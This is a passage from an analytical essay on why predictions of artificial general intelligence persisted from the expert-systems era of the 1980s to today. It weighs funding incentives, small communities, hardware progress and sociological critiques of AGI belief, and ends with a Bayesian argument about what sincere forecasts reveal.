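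Other companies followed. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. The same textbook says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's leading promoter, said a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

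### Why they stayed narrow

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for. For example, if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhea, which a doctor would know to provide, the patient would probably die long before the course was over.

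Expert systems also couldn't learn, so people had to rewrite their rules whenever the facts changed. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that the systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, for instance, so automating it didn't help doctors much.

Expert systems were expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been about $9 million, which DEC could afford out of savings of $25 million or $40 million. But DuPont's savings of $10 million came to only about $100,000 for each system in use, less than the assumed cost of one maintainer. Haigh writes that most companies struggled to build the skills they needed, and the market collapsed.

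Several firms tried to sell "shells", which were expert systems with the rules taken out. But customers wanted the rules, because collecting them was most of the cost of building a system. A program that configured computers was almost useless for diagnosing infections, so even a long series of successful expert systems would not have added up to a general one.

A few projects did aim at something broader. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". In the United States, Doug Lenat started Cyc to give a machine the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of facts would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never reached that point.

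These projects show that the boom had some connection to general intelligence, but Muehlhauser seems right to conclude that it was mostly about narrow products. Crevier remembered that broad AI still seemed many years away at the time, while systems that captured an expert's decisions suddenly seemed close.

### Failed methods and promising demonstrations

The expectation may have lasted partly because researchers blamed each failure on the method they had used. They moved from general reasoning to hand-written knowledge, then to probability and neural networks. Most researchers also assumed that the brain is a physical machine, and if it is, none of these failures showed that AGI was impossible.

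Haigh points out that early forecasts for computer graphics and databases were also too optimistic, and that the technology eventually surpassed them. Such examples make it reasonable to believe that AGI will come eventually, but they don't explain why someone would keep expecting it in 20 years, however many methods fail.

Impressive demonstrations may be one reason the expectation lasted. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT finished SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of colored blocks. It could answer questions such as whether anything was "bigger than every pyramid", work out what a pronoun referred to and explain its own actions. Researchers hoped the same techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue, and that the program was never reliable even within its small simulated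 world.

Dreyfus had already compared this kind of reasoning to climbing a tree and claiming progress toward the moon. But some narrow successes are first steps. A check-reading machine that went on sale in 1996 used a neural network from Bell Labs to recognize handwritten digits. The network was no more general than SHRDLU, but its creators included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later helped develop the methods behind today's AI. Nobody could have told from the two demonstrations alone which would lead further.

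The explanation also fits the 1980s badly. If people tended to see any narrow success as a step toward AGI, the commercial success of expert systems should have led to many AGI forecasts, but it led to hardly any.

### Money and distant dates

AI laboratories needed expensive computers and had little to sell for decades. Haigh thinks the field's health therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was "just around the corner". Patrick Winston of MIT admitted in 1982 that researchers short of money had exaggerated. He feared that the new fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

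Feigenbaum was less cautious, warning that Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and calling for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started a large AI program of its own after promising Congress direct military uses. One test case was a self-driving vehicle, which the agency abandoned at the end of 1987.

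Winston's testimony is strong evidence that researchers exaggerated for money, because he ran one of the laboratories that needed it. But sponsors in the 1980s mostly bought expert systems and military equipment, so funding doesn't explain why anyone went on believing in AGI. Funding is also a weaker explanation for the 1960s than it seems. The agency that paid for most AI research at the time gave money to people it knew, without holding a formal competition or requiring specific results, so those researchers had less need to promise a date.

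The incentive to predict that AGI is near may be stronger now. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if it were further off, and there would be no point if it were any closer.

Forecasters may also choose dates far enough away that nobody will hold them to account. This would fit the many public predictions that put AI 15 to 25 years away. In 1964 a writer in *New Scientist* predicted that "without doubt" a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities within twenty years.

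Distant dates may have protected later forecasters from embarrassment, but they can't explain how the belief survived the failure of the early predictions. The founders chose dates that did embarrass them. Simon's deadlines passed in 1967 and 1980, and he lived until 2001. Minsky lived almost twenty years past the latest reasonable reading of his deadline. Their colleagues noticed, which is probably one reason for the quiet years.

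### Small communities

The revival owes a lot to a few people who knew one another. *Are you feeling it?*, an October 2025 article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, describes how they spread the idea. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose start-up had failed, wanted a title for a book about humanlike AI, and his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later helped set up an annual AGI conference in 2008, and Legg took the term to DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010.

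Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, warned that AGI could be catastrophic. The investor Peter Thiel, an early donor to the institute, heard about AGI from both Goertzel and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is said to have introduced him to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. Thiel later helped fund OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI".

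A Lawfare review of Adam Becker's critical book similarly traces today's hopes and fears to a loose vision that Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge shared long before ChatGPT.

These connections explain well how an unpopular idea reached people with money. They don't explain the period before the 1990s, when the group didn't yet exist, or why people outside it changed their minds. Legg said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on "the lunatic fringe", and that researchers were still rolling their eyes in 2010. Goertzel credits the conference, the companies and the investors, but also says the idea "genuinely started to seem more plausible" when GPT-4 worked better than researchers had expected.

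### Faster computers

Believers could also point out that computers kept getting cheaper and faster, whatever happened to particular AI projects. All three known forecasts from the quiet years extrapolated this trend.

Better hardware made some neglected methods practical. In the 1970s IBM began training a speech recognizer on large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from its antitrust case. By 1984 the recognizer could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. Neural networks likewise needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986, when researchers published an effective way to train them.

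But faster computers didn't make every method work. In the 1980s, DARPA planned a program on the assumption that existing expert systems, vision programs and language programs would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. The hardware improved enormously, but the software still didn't work well enough. A believer in 1985 who expected computers to keep improving would have been right, but could easily have spent a career on methods that faster computers didn't fix.

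The few forecasters who remained in the quiet years used the improvement of computers to predict when artificial general intelligence would arrive. That trend can't be the whole reason they expected it, because most researchers also knew computers were improving and published no dates.

### AI as a technological myth

Sociologists who study expectations examine how predictions affect the present, for example by attracting money or giving scattered researchers a shared goal. A prediction can have these effects whether or not it comes true.

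In *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017), Natale and Ballatore applied this approach to early AI. They searched issues of *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975, found about 1,840 relevant articles and read roughly 200 closely. Many were by leading AI researchers, so the exaggeration did not come only from journalists.

They found that writers tended to describe machines in human terms, as in a 1971 headline about a Japanese robot with "real feeling", which meant a sense of touch. Writers also tended to assume that machines would soon overcome their current shortcomings. Donald Michie, for example, wrote in 1972 that no single technique would bring about a "magic transformation", but added that the consequences of better ways to represent chess knowledge "could be great".

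The third habit was argument. Skeptics were writing in the same magazines by the early 1960s, when optimism was at its height. Natale and Ballatore think this criticism helped sustain the idea by drawing attention to it. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal powers, where believers and skeptics have kept responding to each other for generations. In a later book chapter, they say that AI's repeated failures also helped renew the belief by prolonging the argument.

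Natale and Ballatore call the thinking machine a "myth" in the sense used by the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". They also adopt a rule from the sociology of science that the same kinds of causes should explain both true and false beliefs.

The study's evidence for the first two habits is good. The claim about controversy is harder to test because almost any history would fit it. Criticism is supposed to have kept the belief alive, but if critics had been silent, one could have said that the belief spread because nobody opposed it. Expert systems also had prominent critics, yet interest in the systems collapsed within a few years. The study also stops in 1975, so it provides little evidence about how the idea survived the quiet years.

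### AGI as a faith or a conspiracy theory

In his article, Heaven makes the sharper criticism that belief in AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory". He says a conspiracy theory needs an idea flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future for people who uncover a hidden truth, and a hope of salvation.

He finds all of these in talk about AGI. AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can show that it has failed to arrive. Believers say that a person either sees what is coming or doesn't. Some expect a machine that will cure disease and bring abundance, and others expect it to kill everyone, but both groups expect an event that divides history in two.

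Heaven's main source is Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who once studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. Heaven sees a milder version of this in the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. The model disappointed many enthusiasts, who moved their predicted dates for AGI later instead of questioning whether it would come.

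He also argues that a vague goal benefits companies by letting them raise money for a race to AGI without agreeing on what would count as reaching it, and that a promise to solve everything later can draw money and attention away from problems people could work on now. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* likewise argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people trying to build it.

Heaven says the comparison is imperfect and that he isn't dismissing the field's results. Kelly Joyce, a sociologist he interviewed, gives the more ordinary explanation that the technology industry has always promised too much and people keep believing its promises.

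The criticism about definitions is the strongest part of this case. A goal that can mean passing a psychological test or earning $100 billion is very likely to be met eventually under some definition. The argument about GPT-5 is much weaker, because a forecaster who sees a disappointing result should move the date later. It would be suspicious if dates only moved in that direction, but the AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, when progress sped up.

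The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that there isn't any evidence that AGI is "right around the corner". That judgment was defensible in October 2025, but it is harder to defend after 2026, when AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected. Still, this faster progress doesn't show that AGI is near.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Heaven that AGI might be five years away. He said that the real article of faith was the belief that it won't come.

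### The case that the believers were right

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, once shared many of these doubts. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and was surprised to find it dominated by the risks of advanced AI. He wrote in Vox that this was a distraction from global poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

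He had reasoned that if AI was going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or had little reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that relied on imagining technology that didn't exist. He still thinks such speculation is difficult, but says it worked "shockingly well in this case".

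The people Matthews met had staked their careers on their view. Chris Olah went on to help found Anthropic and the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded an AI safety laboratory. Matthews also points to short-term forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, though they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews put it on track for $650–700 billion.

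This is a fair admission of error, and the forecasts were good. But Matthews now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded this community and once employed Cotra. He also names people whose bets succeeded, and a reader can't tell how many similar people bet wrongly. He does cite one group, the futurists known as Extropians, as a case of such speculation "going badly wrong".

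The believers of 2015 were right that AI would soon matter a great deal. That is a weaker claim than any dated forecast of AGI, and its success depended on when they made it. Suppose the release of ChatGPT in 2022 counts as AI transforming the world. A prediction that this would happen within eleven years, the time between the conference and Matthews's essay, would have been wrong in each of the 55 years from 1956 to 2010 and first been right in 2011. The believers of 2015 did have better evidence than most earlier believers, since neural networks had made a breakthrough in recognizing images in 2012. Their success supports taking the idea seriously in 2015 much more than it supports having believed it since 1956.

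### Telling incentives from good judgment

An optimistic statement reveals little about what a person believes if they would gain by making it anyway. Suppose that 90% of researchers who expect AGI soon would say so in a grant application, and so would 60% of those who don't. If half of all researchers expect it soon, hearing one say so raises the chance that he or she means it only from 50% to 60%:

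0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Suppose that 30% of people who expect AGI soon would give up a good career to work on it, compared with 3% of those who don't. The same calculation then gives a 91% chance that someone who gives up such a career expects AGI soon. This is why the careers Matthews describes are better evidence of sincerity than a company's announcements. But a sincere prediction isn't necessarily accurate. Members of religious movements have also given up careers, and the immortalists in Arizona seem to have been sincere.

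Private forecasts would be better evidence of whether incentives drive the predicted dates. If they do, the same person should give earlier dates to investors than to colleagues or in an anonymous survey. The ten-year gap that AI Impacts found between public statements and surveys may partly reflect this, but it has other possible explanations. Internal forecasts and old letters from the laboratories would test the idea more directly.

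Money alone does not explain the timing of AGI forecasts. It would have produced many in the mid-1980s, when AI funding boomed, and few in the early 2000s, when the subject could damage a researcher's reputation, but the record is almost the opposite. Incentives explain the forecasts of today's company leaders much better than those Legg or Goertzel made twenty years ago.

Forecasters with good judgment should also have given good reasons for their predictions. If a forecaster expected progress to come from hand-written rules, the success of neural networks doesn't vindicate that reasoning, even if AGI arrives soon. David Waltz reasoned much better in 1988, when he saw that a machine would have to learn much of its own structure. His employer sold very large computers, which gave him a commercial reason to say that AI needed them, but his argument has held up.
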